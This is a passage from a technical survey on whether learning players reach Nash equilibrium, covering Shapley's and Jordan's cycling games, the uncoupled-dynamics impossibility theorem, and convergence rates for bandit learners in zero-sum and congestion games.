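In the stag hunt, all-stag is a strict equilibrium. If the partner hunts stag 95% of the time, stag yields an average of 2.85 and hare 1.975. As long as the partner keeps doing this, stag's score rises relative to hare's by an average of 0.875γ per round, and since the step sizes sum to infinity, the probability of hare goes to zero. The same happens to the partner, so both become more committed to stag. All-hare is also strict, so the equilibrium that two players reach in this way need not be the one with the highest payoff.

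At a mixed equilibrium, all actions in use pay the same, so nothing pulls the scores back after a chance deviation. For small deviations from 50–50 in matching pennies, the log-odds of the two players under exponential weights follow

$$\dot\ell_1 = \ell_2, \qquad \dot\ell_2 = -\ell_1$$

which is motion around a circle. Random payoffs push the players from one circle to another, and there is no force toward the center. For exponential weights with a constant learning rate, *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (2024) likewise rules out convergence in games like matching pennies. It also proves that the probability of playing a given strict equilibrium in the next round converges to either 0 or 1.

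This is consistent with the theorems for zero-sum games, many of which have only mixed equilibria, because the two sets of results concern different quantities and different rules. In two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play and exponential weights converge only in their time averages.

The actor–critic process brings the strategies in use to a mixed equilibrium, but it is not in the family that Giannou and colleagues study. Exponential weights, which is in that family, sums payoff differences without discounting them, so an old advantage stays in the score until later losses cancel it. In the actor–critic process, the strategy moves toward the latest response and loses part of its old value at every step. This fading makes W shrink in matching pennies. Q-learning at a fixed temperature also settles in matching pennies because it lets old payoffs fade.

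Generic potential games avoid the conflict because they always have at least one strict equilibrium. Cohen and colleagues can therefore prove that exponential weights converges from any starting point in these games. Giannou and colleagues guarantee convergence in every game that has a strict equilibrium, but only from starting points near that equilibrium.

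## Proofs that play cannot always converge

The convergence theorems for fading exploration cover zero-sum games, potential games, games in which one player has two actions, and starting points close to a strict equilibrium. Outside these cases, players with fading exploration cycle forever in some games. There are also proofs that whole families of learning rules must fail to reach Nash equilibrium in some game.

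### Shapley's game

In 1964 Shapley showed that fictitious play can fail to converge once two players have three actions each. In his numerical example, the row player wants to match the column player's action, while the column player wants to play 3 against 1, 1 against 2 and 2 against 3.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
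| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. Suppose instead that both start with action 1. The column player gets nothing and, after a while, switches to 3. The row player then gets nothing and eventually switches to 3 too, so the column player moves to 2. Play passes through (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2) and (2,1) and returns to (1,1).

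Each switch takes longer than the last, because the losing player's belief is an average over the whole past, and new evidence has to outweigh a growing history. Eventually each run is about 1.466 times as long as the one before (the solution of θ³ = θ² + 1), so each cycle of six runs takes 9.9 times as long as the previous cycle. The averages never settle because each run, when it ends, makes up 32% of all rounds played so far. When the row player is about to leave action 1, it has played its three actions 59%, 28% and 13% of the time, and the column player has played its actions 41%, 19% and 41% of the time. Against that average, the column player could gain 0.22.

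The argument that proved convergence in matching pennies shows what goes wrong. Let W be the sum of the payoffs that the two players expect from their best responses. Under the best-response dynamics,

$$\dot W = u_1 + u_2 - W$$

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of the pair of actions now in use. In matching pennies these cancel, so W falls to zero, its value at equilibrium. In Shapley's cycle every pair pays the players 1 in total, so W approaches 1. At the Nash equilibrium W is 2/3, which means that the beliefs cannot approach it. The players actually earn more by cycling than they would at equilibrium, because they avoid the three cells that pay nothing.

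Shapley's proof covers a whole class of games defined by the order of the payoffs, under any rule for breaking ties. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) generalizes it to any number of players. In this version, an arrow runs from one pure profile to another if a single player prefers to make that switch. If a set of profiles forms a cycle with no arrow leading out, the cycle attracts nearby play under both the best-response dynamics and the replicator equation. Shapley's cycle is of this kind when the three empty cells are strictly the worst for both players. Average play does converge to equilibrium around a stable four-step cycle, such as the one in matching pennies. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) mentions a numerical example, found by Cowan in 1992, in which fictitious play is chaotic.

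Whether fictitious play converges can depend on where it starts. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, drew the players' first strategies at random and reached Nash equilibrium about a third of the time in a representative game of Shapley's class. This can happen when both players always switch in the same round, so that they go around the three empty cells and the average frequency of each action approaches one third. Such convergence is fragile, because a single random choice by one player can break the synchrony, and fictitious play never leaves the six-step cycle after entering it.

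### Why fading exploration inherits the cycle

Suppose the players of Shapley's game are epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate ε, so they choose a random action with probability ε and otherwise a best response to their beliefs. The random choices pull beliefs toward uniform play, which is also the equilibrium. All actions have the same payoff against uniform play, so shrinking a deviation from it makes the payoff differences smaller without changing which action is best. The players therefore follow the same cycle, shrunk toward the center by the factor 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the hexagon traced by the averages is 10% smaller. As ε decays to zero, the hexagon grows back to full size.

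Softmax players settle if they explore enough. Near uniform play, a small deviation rotates while its size changes at a rate proportional to −τ + 1/6, where τ is the temperature, so it dies out only while τ is above 1/6. Players who lower their temperature past 1/6 leave the equilibrium, much as they do at 1/4 in the three-player ring.

Neither result depends on how slowly exploration fades. Leslie and Collins's theorem on fictitious play with vanishing mistakes confines the beliefs to the sets where the best-response dynamics can end up, and Shapley's cycle is one of these sets. A slower schedule gives each player better information about the others' past behavior, but that doesn't prevent the cycle, which occurs even when players know their own payoffs and see every action of the opponent.

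### Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem

Could a cleverer rule do better? Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, answer with a theorem that makes no assumption about whether players best-respond, improve their payoffs or behave sensibly at all. They assume only that the rule is uncoupled. Player k's strategy changes according to

$$\dot x_k = F_k(x;\,u_k)$$

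where x is the current strategies of all players and u_k is player k's own payoff function. A player may see exactly how the others are playing and may know its own payoffs in every situation, but it does not know what the others want. Without this restriction the problem is trivial. If x* is the equilibrium, the rule that moves everyone straight toward x* always works, but computing x* takes everybody's payoffs.

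The proof uses the three-player ring in which each player wants to differ from the one before. The economist James Jordan introduced this game in 1993 and showed that fictitious play cycles in it. Hart and Mas-Colell vary the payoffs a little. Player k gets a_k, a number close to 1, for heads against tails and gets exactly 1 for tails against heads. Write x_k for the probability that player k shows heads. A player mixes only if both coins pay it the same, which requires

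$$a_k\,(1 - x_{k-1}) = x_{k-1}$$

The game has no pure equilibrium, so this holds for all three players in the only equilibrium, and player 1 shows heads with probability a₂/(1 + a₂). Player 1's equilibrium strategy thus depends on player 2's payoff, which player 1 does not know.

The contradiction takes four steps.

1. Start from Jordan's game, where all a_k = 1 and everyone mixes 50–50. Raise only a₂ to 1.2. The equilibrium moves to (0.545, 0.5, 0.5).
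2. If the rule converges to equilibrium in the new game, player 1 must stand still at that point. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so it must also stand still at (0.545, 0.5, 0.5) in Jordan's game.
3. The same goes for every other value of a₂ near 1. In Jordan's game, then, when the others are at 50–50, player 1 does not react to its own displacement from 50–50. Neither do the other two players.
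4. Near the equilibrium, the matrix that describes the motion therefore has zeros on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so their real parts add up to zero and cannot all be negative. But they must all be negative if small deviations are to die out.

Varying two of the payoffs at once shows that the matrix is even more restricted, with each player moving only when the player before it is away from 50–50. The matrix's eigenvalues are then the three cube roots of a single number, so at least one has a positive real part unless that number is zero. At zero temperature, the softmax eigenvalues found earlier for the ring are the cube roots of −1/8.

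Softmax learners at τ = 0.5 converge to the Nash equilibrium in Jordan's game. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they miss the equilibrium in nearby games. With a₂ = 1.2, they settle at about (0.524, 0.524, 0.476) instead of the equilibrium at (0.545, 0.5, 0.5). The entropy term stabilizes play by making each learner react to its own displacement, which step 3 rules out.

The argument also helps explain why the positive theorems concern games such as two-player zero-sum and potential games. As Hart and Mas-Colell point out, a player's own payoffs in these games reveal the other player's incentives, so the rule has more information to use.

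### Which learners the theorem covers

The theorem is about differential equations with smooth right-hand sides. The rule is deterministic, does not change over time, and depends only on the players' current strategies. The equilibrium has to be stable in the strict sense that all eigenvalues have negative real parts.

A typical learner with decaying exploration violates most of these conditions because it draws its actions at random, stores value estimates, and has an exploration rate or temperature that depends on the round number. The theorem therefore does not directly rule out its convergence. The dependence on time matters because, as Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006) notes, players who can follow a clock could use the first million rounds to communicate their payoffs to each other through their actions, after which uncoupledness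 would no longer restrict them.

Ordinary exploration schedules don't do this. The actor–critic process, for example, ends up following the best-response dynamics, which are uncoupled and don't depend explicitly on time. These dynamics jump where a player's best response changes, so they are not smooth and the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but Jordan's cycle shows that they fail to converge in the same game. For standard learners, the theorem helps explain why failures like Shapley's and Jordan's keep turning up, and suggests that adjusting the schedule will not remove them.

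### A loop of equilibria

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), by Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, drops the assumption of uncoupledness and allows any rule that maps the current strategies continuously to later ones, even one that uses everybody's payoffs. Their example is a two-player game with three actions each, due to Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. If the loop is exactly the set where the motion ends, some strategy profiles must never flow to it. Otherwise the flow would shrink the space of all strategy profiles, which has no hole, onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible.

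The theorem excludes rules whose recurrent points (those that play returns to, allowing for arbitrarily small jumps) are exactly the Nash equilibria. It permits a rule that leads players from any starting point to one preselected equilibrium. But such a rule drives players away from all the other equilibria, and somebody has to choose that equilibrium.

One objection is that a continuum of equilibria is a rare coincidence, and Milionis and colleagues confirm that some rule does work for every nondegenerate game. The rule moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to how much the players could still gain by deviating, so it stops at any other equilibrium it starts from. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding the chosen equilibrium. The obstacle also returns for approximate equilibria. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no rule for the Kohlberg–Mertens game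 has exactly the δ-Nash equilibria as its recurrent points, for δ up to about 0.09. With a smaller δ, the same is true of all games close enough to it.

Random rules and rules with memory are outside this theorem as well, so its bearing on exploring learners is indirect.

### How much players have to tell each other

Lower bounds on communication apply to every uncoupled rule, with any memory, randomness or exploration schedule. Suppose Alice has one player's payoff table, Bob has the other's, and they want to find a δ-Nash equilibrium by exchanging messages. They could simulate an uncoupled learning rule by telling each other their player's action in each round. With N actions per player, this takes about 2 log₂ N bits a round. If finding a δ-Nash equilibrium requires many bits, the rule must take many rounds.

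Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, prove lower bounds on the number of rounds players need to reach a δ-approximate equilibrium, for some constant δ. For two players with N actions each, this number grows at least like a power of N. For n players with two actions each, it grows exponentially in n, even if a small fraction of the players may play badly. Earlier bounds covered only pure and exact equilibria.

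The power of N and the constant δ are small, so the theorem implies little about two players with a handful of actions. The problem is easy for large δ, and at δ of about 0.38 two players can find an approximate equilibrium by exchanging a number of bits that grows only like a power of log N. Finding a correlated equilibrium also takes much less communication, since n players with few actions can do it by exchanging an amount of information polynomial in n. The exponential communication requirement for many players is specific to Nash equilibrium.

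### Search that never fades

These results leave room for rules that combine memory with random search. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) study players who see all actions and know their own payoffs, beginning with games that have a pure equilibrium. Players who remember only the last round cannot always find it, even if they randomize. In one three-by-three game with a single pure equilibrium, every profile has at least one player who is already best-responding. For a rule to find the equilibrium in every such game, that player must keep the same action, because there is another game, with the same payoffs for that player, in which the current profile is the only equilibrium. So at most one player moves at a time, and play that starts away from the equilibrium never reaches it.

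If players remember the last two rounds, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. Each player repeats their action if no one changed actions between those rounds and their own action is a best response. Otherwise, they choose uniformly at random. Once a pure equilibrium is played twice in a row, play stays there forever. If any other profile is repeated, at least one player starts choosing at random. The search can be slow because the players have to hit on the equilibrium by chance twice in a row. With ten players and two actions each, there are 1,024 profiles, so if only one of them is an equilibrium, the search takes about a million rounds.

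Jaggard, Lutz and colleagues (2014), in *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics*, show that a deterministic rule that remembers three rounds also reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, so randomness isn't essential. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, consider games without ties that have a pure equilibrium and many more players than actions. In all but a tiny fraction of these games, players who best-respond with occasional pauses reach a pure equilibrium, using only one round of memory. Their result does not cover how long this takes.

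For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell apply the same idea to blocks of rounds. The players search at random until a block repeats exactly and each player's frequencies in it are close to a best response, and then they lock in. With enough memory, the strategies in use converge to a δ-Nash equilibrium in every game. For the three-player ring and δ = 0.2, the proof gives a block length of 60 rounds. The chance that random play repeats such a block is 1 in 8⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵⁴, so the procedure is impractical for learning a game, although it shows that convergence is possible in principle.

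### Players who see only their own payoffs

In regret testing, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young published in 2006, a player does not need to know that it has an opponent. It keeps one mixed strategy for a long block of rounds and occasionally tries each action at random. At the end of the block, it compares the average payoff from each action's trials with its overall average. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise, it usually keeps the old one. In matching pennies, about one in a hundred random pairs of strategies is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium, so the players soon find one and tend to stay there. With suitable settings, play is close to equilibrium most of the time in any finite two-player game.

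Young's trial-and-error learning (2009) is designed to reach pure equilibria. A content player repeats its action, experiments at a small constant rate and keeps a new action only if its payoff is higher. If its payoff drops and stays low although it has not changed its action, it becomes discontent. It then tries actions at random until it settles on one, and is more likely to settle on an action with a high payoff. In generic games with a pure equilibrium, the players spend nearly all their time at one if experiments are rare.

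Under an ordinary decaying schedule, a player makes random choices to learn about payoffs, then moves to whatever looks best. Under these rules, a player who finds that it could do better jumps at random, however late in the game. These jumps get players out of cycles like Shapley's. Hart and Mas-Colell suspect that this exhaustive experimentation is the key ingredient. In Jordan's game, the best-response cycle returns even if the only added requirement is that players never choose the currently worse action.

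They also note that a player who sees only its own payoffs must keep experimenting even when it seems to be at an equilibrium, because another player's change might have made its action inferior. Under a rule that does not change over time, play can therefore be near equilibrium most of the time but cannot settle.

Yakov Babichenko's *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (2012) proves that no completely uncoupled (payoff-based) rule with finite memory leads to pure Nash equilibria in almost all games that have them, where "leads to" means that the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium goes to 1. For δ-Nash equilibria, a rule with finite memory does exist, and with probability 1 the players eventually reach one and stay there. The negative result is consistent with trial-and-error learning, because at any fixed rate of experimentation the share of rounds spent at a pure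 equilibrium stays below 1. It does not apply to a learner with a decaying schedule, because that learner has to count the rounds, and a count that grows forever takes unlimited memory.

### Learners that anticipate

Memory can also help without random search. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who store a filtered record of their past payoffs along with their strategy. The record lets them estimate where payoffs are heading. In Jordan's ring, let d_k be player k's deviation from 50–50, and suppose that each player moves against the deviation it forecasts for the player before it:

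$$\dot d_k = -\big(d_{k-1} + \gamma\,\dot d_{k-1}\big)$$

Without anticipation (γ = 0), deviations spiral outward, but they die out if γ is above 1/2. The stored record makes this convergence possible, because Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem applies only to players with no memory beyond their current strategies.

Toonsi and Shamma prove that for every isolated equilibrium in which all players use all their actions, some uncoupled rule of this family attracts nearby play. The rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. The theorem does not include a method for finding a rule that suits a given game. Toonsi and Shamma also prove that no linear rule of the family works in every game. For any rule that settles in Jordan's ring, multiplying one player's payoffs by some positive number makes the equilibrium unstable, even though it does not change any player's preferences. In the equation above,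 this happens when the multiplier μ is less than 1/(8γ³), which is 1/8 for γ = 1.

Abdelraouf and colleagues found that stable linear filters of past payoffs cannot hold players at the mixed equilibrium of the matching game. Toonsi and Shamma show that unstable filters can, but a learner using one may fail to settle on the best action even if its payoffs never change.

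## How fast players can reach equilibrium when they see only their own payoffs

Most convergence theorems for decaying exploration show where play ends up but not how long it takes to get there. For two-player zero-sum games, researchers have since worked out how many rounds players need when they see only their own payoffs. Bringing the players' current strategies close to equilibrium takes far more rounds than bringing their average strategies over time close to it, and no exploration schedule can remove this difference.

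### The exploitability gap

Let L(x, y) be the row player's expected loss when the players use the mixed strategies x and y. The column player wins what the row player loses, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The exploitability gap adds up what the two players could gain by deviating:

$$G(x,y) = \max_{y'} L(x,y') - \min_{x'} L(x',y)$$

In matching pennies, this gap is W = |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, which shrank to zero in the argument about fictitious play. A pair of strategies with a gap of δ is a δ-Nash equilibrium, and the gap is zero only at an exact equilibrium.

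Learning is random, so the gap in round t varies between runs. A guarantee in expectation bounds the average gap over many runs, while a high-probability guarantee bounds the gap itself in, say, 99.9% of runs, usually in all rounds at once. If the players are at an exact equilibrium in round t in 99% of runs and have a gap of 1 in the rest, the expected gap is 0.01, but a bound that holds in 99.9% of runs must be at least 1.

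For time averages the answer is simple. Add the two players' regrets over T rounds. The payoffs they actually received cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{R_{\text{row}} + R_{\text{col}}}{T} = \max_{y} L(\bar x, y) - \min_{x} L(x, \bar y)$$

where bars mark average strategies. The right-hand side is the gap of the averages. Good payoff-only bandit algorithms keep regret at about √T, so the gap of the averages falls like t^(−1/2), and no algorithm can do better in general. Averages are of little use to players who have something at stake in every round, though, and nobody has a simple way to average strategies that neural networks represent.

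### Equilibrium play hides the game

*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that the strategies in use must converge more slowly. The proof uses a family of games with a small hidden number h, positive or negative. Each entry in a game's matrix is the row player's chance of losing 1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − h | 1/3 + h |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

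The column player's equilibrium strategy is 50–50 whatever h is. The row player's equilibrium strategy chooses row 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6h), which is 0.515 if h = 0.01 and 0.485 if h = −0.01. So the row player has to find out the sign of h, and if its probability of choosing row 1 ends up on the wrong side of one half, the gap is at least |h|/2.

Suppose the column player chooses column 1 with probability ½ + d. The row player then loses with probability

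$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac{d}{3} - 2dh \ \text{ in row 1}, \qquad \tfrac12 - \tfrac{d}{3} \ \text{ in row 2}$$

The hidden number h appears only in the product dh. If the column player is exactly at equilibrium, d is zero, both rows lose half the time, and the row player learns nothing about h however long it plays. When |h| = 0.01 and the column player always chooses column 1, row 1 loses 65.7% or 67.7% of the time, depending on the sign of h, and about 2,200 trials of row 1 are enough to tell which with reasonable confidence. If the column player instead chooses column 1 with probability 0.51, row 1 loses 50.31% or 50.35% of the time, and reaching the same confidence takes about six million trials, even if the row player knows that probability exactly.

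### Counting the information

Each trial of row 1 adds an amount of information proportional to (dh)². To learn the sign of h by round T, the row player therefore needs

$$h^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t^{\,2} \;\gtrsim\; 1$$

If the column player kept d at one half, the row player could detect any |h| above about T^(−1/2), the ordinary statistical rate. But when the column player is off balance by d, the row player can gain about |d|/3 by deviating, so a small gap requires a small d.

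Suppose the players guarantee a gap of about t^(−a) with high probability. Then d_t is at most of order t^(−a), the sum is at most of order T^(1−2a), and the row player cannot detect an h smaller than about T^(−(1/2−a)). The row player will therefore have a gap of that size in one of the games. The guarantee can hold only if a ≤ 1/2 − a, so a is at most 1/4 and the best possible rate is t^(−1/4).

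A guarantee in expectation could hold at a faster rate because it permits rare, large deviations. A column player who moves to d = ½ with probability t^(−a) and otherwise stays at 50–50 raises the expected gap by only about t^(−a), and the expected information per round is of order t^(−a) instead of t^(−2a). The same calculation gives a ≤ (1 − a)/2, so the best possible rate is t^(−1/3).

Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10⁴ rounds for time averages. For the strategies in use, it takes 10⁶ rounds in expectation and 10⁸ with high probability. But the constants matter. Fiegel and colleagues prove a lower bound of t^(−1/4)/236 on the root-mean-square gap. This is below 0.01 from the first round, so the theorem doesn't limit how fast players can reach that accuracy. For a gap of 0.0001, it shows that players cannot be sure of getting there in fewer than about three million rounds.

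The theorem assumes that the row player never sees the column player's actions. It allows any memory, any randomness and any exploration schedule.

### Exploring together

The algorithm in *The Harder Path* that matches these bounds uses a nearly ordinary decaying exploration schedule. In round t, both players explore with probability ε_t, and otherwise both play their current estimates of an equilibrium. The probability ε_t must go to zero while its sum over rounds grows without limit, much as the GLIE conditions require for a single learner. In an exploring round, each player takes one step of a version of exponential weights that uses only its own payoffs. Each player's estimate is the average of its strategies from those steps.

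If ε_t falls like t^(−b), the optimal rate comes from b = 1/3. Exploration adds about T^(−b) to the expected gap in round T. The players have had about T^(1−b) exploring rounds by then, so the average has a gap of about T^(−(1−b)/2). These two quantities are equal at b = 1/3. With that schedule, after a million rounds the players explore 1% of the time and have done so about 15,000 times. With a 1/t schedule, they would have explored about 14 times.

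The players must explore in the same rounds, and each must know when the other is exploring. Before the game, they draw one shared random number between 0 and 1. Each player then adds ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ and so on to that number and explores whenever the total passes a whole number. Ordinary epsilon-greedy players instead choose their exploring rounds privately. If a column player explored this way 1% of the time, the row player could not tell the exploring rounds from the rest. The row player would face an average strategy with d of at most 0.005 and would get a hundredth of the information.

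The method assumes a shared draw, but the usual definition of an uncoupled rule in this literature excludes shared randomness. The draw also fixes in advance the rounds in which the players are weakest, so an outsider who learned the number would know when to exploit them. Fiegel and colleagues concede that the players still have to compute an average in almost every round, though convergence of the strategies in use was supposed to make this unnecessary.

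### Penalties that fade

The other approach changes the payoffs instead of scheduling exploration. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used it to prove the first finite convergence rate for the current strategies of players who see only their own payoffs. Each player adds the entropy bonus to its payoffs, which makes the logit QRE an exact equilibrium of the modified game. The QRE moves as the temperature falls, and the players track it. The temperature falls like t^(−1/8) and is still 0.18 after a million rounds. The gap falls at the same rate with high probability, or like t^(−1/6) in expectation with other settings. At t^(−1/8), reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10¹⁶ rounds.

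In *The Harder Path* the temperature τ stays fixed. In each round a player first pulls its strategy slightly toward uniform, then makes an exponential-weights update using the payoff it received divided by the probability of the action it played. Earlier work biased these payoff estimates to limit their noise, but Fiegel and colleagues show that the bias is unnecessary. After T rounds the players are within about 1/(τ√T) of the QRE, which has a gap of order τ. Setting τ to about T^(−1/4) balances the two errors and gives the optimal T^(−1/4) rate. When each player has two actions, the proven bound on the root-mean-square gap is about 7T^(−1/4), which falls to 0.01 after about 250 billion rounds.

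The players have to know T in advance, and the guarantee is weak before round T. With T = 10⁸, it gives no useful bound until about round 10,000, and in round one million it allows a gap about three times as large as the optimal rate would. Letting the temperature fall like t^(−1/4) would be the natural fix, but the 2025 paper could not prove that this works. When an equilibrium strategy leaves some action unused, the QRE may approach the equilibrium too slowly. Restarting with ever longer horizons works, but it needs the shared draw again.

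Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, solve the problem with a different penalty. In place of entropy, each player pays

$$-\tau_t \sum_a \ln p(a)$$

which grows without limit as any action's probability goes to zero. To see its effect on exploration, hold the opponent fixed and let ℓ(a) be the loss from action a. The player's best strategy is then p(a) = τ/(ℓ(a) − c), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two actions, one of which loses 0.5 more than the other, and τ = 0.01, the player chooses the worse action 2% of the time. A softmax player at the same temperature would choose it about twice in 10²² rounds. Under the log-barrier, an action that is twice as bad gets roughly half the probability, so exploring any one action costs at most τ per round.

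If τ_t falls like t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, and the step size falls like t^(−3/4), the gap falls like t^(−1/4) with high probability at every round. The players don't need to know the number of rounds in advance or share a random draw. The proof doesn't compute its constants, which, according to the paper, are probably large in theory but reasonable in practice. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) establishes the same rate for some zero-sum games with changing states.

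### Playing the average

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for playing the average strategies, which can converge faster than the latest ones. Each player runs a learning algorithm internally but plays the running average of the strategies it proposes. The algorithm needs the payoffs of the player's actions against the opponent's latest internal strategy, which the opponent never plays. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the player can calculate the payoffs it needs from those against successive averages. If an action earns 0.28 against the average of the opponent's first nine strategies and 0.30 against the average of the first ten, it earns 10 × 0.30 − 9 × 0.28 = 0.48 against the tenth.

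With full information about payoffs, this makes the strategies in use converge as fast as the averages. Players who see only their own payoffs have to estimate the averages, and the subtraction magnifies their errors. An error of 0.01 in each of the two numbers above could shift the result by 0.19. The players therefore hold their strategies fixed for about n⁴ rounds in phase n while mixing in uniform exploration at rate 1/n. The gap in phase n is about 1/n, and n phases take about n⁵ rounds, so the gap after t rounds is about t^(−1/5) with high probability.

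*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to players who choose from any bounded convex set, as in pricing or routing, and reaches a rate of t^(−1/4). The players observe the expected payoff of their two strategies, without the noise of sampled actions. A player can therefore estimate how its payoff changes with its strategy by comparing the payoff of its average strategy with that of a slightly shifted one and dividing the difference by the size of the shift. Because the payoffs are noise-free, this rate is not comparable with the rates for players who see one sampled payoff.

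### Seeing the opponent's actions

The lower bound no longer holds if the players see each other's actions. In the game with the hidden number, a row player who knows that the column player chose column 1 compares loss probabilities of 2/3 − h and 2/3 + h, and the difference between them does not shrink as the column player approaches 50–50.

Ordinary decaying exploration does not benefit fully from this. In *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze players who estimate the payoff table, play its equilibrium and explore uniformly with probability ε. They obtain a convergence rate of only t^(−1/4). As in Chapman and colleagues' analysis, the players choose a pair of actions that neither favors with a probability of order ε². After T rounds the estimates are off by about 1/(ε√T), while exploration adds an error of about ε, and the two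 errors are equal when ε = T^(−1/4).

The players cannot simply drop the pairs that look bad, as this table of the row player's losses shows.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −h |
| Row 3 | 0 | h | 0 |

For a small positive h, playing row 3 with column 3 has a gap of 2h. To measure h, the players must sample row 2 with column 3 or row 3 with column 2, and both pairs have a gap above 1.

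The algorithm by Hait and colleagues also uses the log-barrier penalty. In blocks of doubling length, the players estimate the payoff table from the previous block, solve the game with the penalty added, and play that solution throughout the block. The gap falls like t^(−1/2) with high probability. In simulations of two security games, where the players had 61 and 21 actions in one and 39 and 35 in the other, the algorithm had the smallest gap of the six tested over ten million rounds. Most of the six converged at close to their predicted speed.

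With k actions per player, the bound is proportional to k²/√t. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves it to √(k/t) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. When k = 10, this reduces the number of rounds needed to reach the same gap by a factor of about a thousand, ignoring logarithms. The method is not yet practical. With two actions per player and 99% confidence, the prescribed settings make the first phase last more than seven million rounds, and that phase only lowers the guaranteed gap from 2 to 1.

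Seeing the opponent's actions also helps a player whose opponent is not trying to converge. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proves that in any fixed game, a player with this information can limit its total shortfall from the game's value to the order of (ln T)². Without this information, the shortfall can grow like √T even when each player has only two actions.

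In all the algorithms below, the guaranteed gap shrinks at the same rate as the exploration or the penalty, up to logarithmic factors. Every exploration or penalty schedule decays much more slowly than 1/t.

| Algorithm | What fades | Guaranteed gap | Rounds to a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | Entropy bonus, t^(−1/8) | t^(−1/8), high probability | 10¹⁶ |
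| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | Uniform exploration, t^(−1/5) | t^(−1/5), high probability | 10¹⁰ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025, with a shared draw | Joint exploration, t^(−1/3) | t^(−1/3), in expectation | 10⁶ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | Log-barrier, t^(−1/4) | t^(−1/4), high probability | 10⁸ |
| Hait and colleagues, 2026, with actions observed | Log-barrier, t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/2), high probability | 10⁴ |

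### A rate for congestion games

*Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) proves a convergence rate for symmetric congestion games, which are outside the zero-sum class. In a congestion game, a type of potential game, players choose resources such as roads, and each resource costs more the more players use it. The game is symmetric when all players have the same options. Players see the cost of the resources they chose and how many others chose them.

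The algorithm aims for the equilibrium in which all players use the same mixed strategy. Ordinary learners tend to move away from it. With two drivers and two roads, if one driver favors the first road, the other does better on the second, so a small difference between them grows. To counter this, the algorithm adds a penalty that pulls each player toward the group's average strategy, which players can estimate from the traffic they observe. The penalty is zero when all strategies are equal, so unlike an entropy bonus, it does not shift the equilibrium. With exploration that fades to zero, the most any player could gain by deviating falls like t^(−1/3) in expectation, from any starting point.

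All players have to run the algorithm and know how many players there are, and the equilibrium they reach can be a poor one. For example, suppose two drivers choose between two roads, and each road has a cost of 1 for a driver alone on it and 2 for each driver if they share it. If both drivers choose at random with equal probability, they are at a Nash equilibrium with an average cost of 1.5 each. Taking separate roads is also a Nash equilibrium, with a cost of 1 each.

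## Tests in matrix games with simulated and human players

The algorithms with proven convergence rates are special constructions. Most learners use simpler methods, such as Q-learning with a falling temperature, and few theorems cover how these methods perform over a few hundred rounds. Researchers have therefore simulated them in particular games and counted how often play ended at an equilibrium, and at which one. Economists have also studied how people play games where learning theory predicts cycles.

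### Cooling in games with a penalty

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) simulates pairs of Q-learners that always receive equal payoffs. Independent learners estimate one value for each of their own actions. Joint-action learners see what the partner does, estimate a value for each pair of actions, and average these values, weighted by how often the partner has taken each action. Both kinds choose actions by softmax, with a temperature of 16 × 0.9ᵗ in round t.

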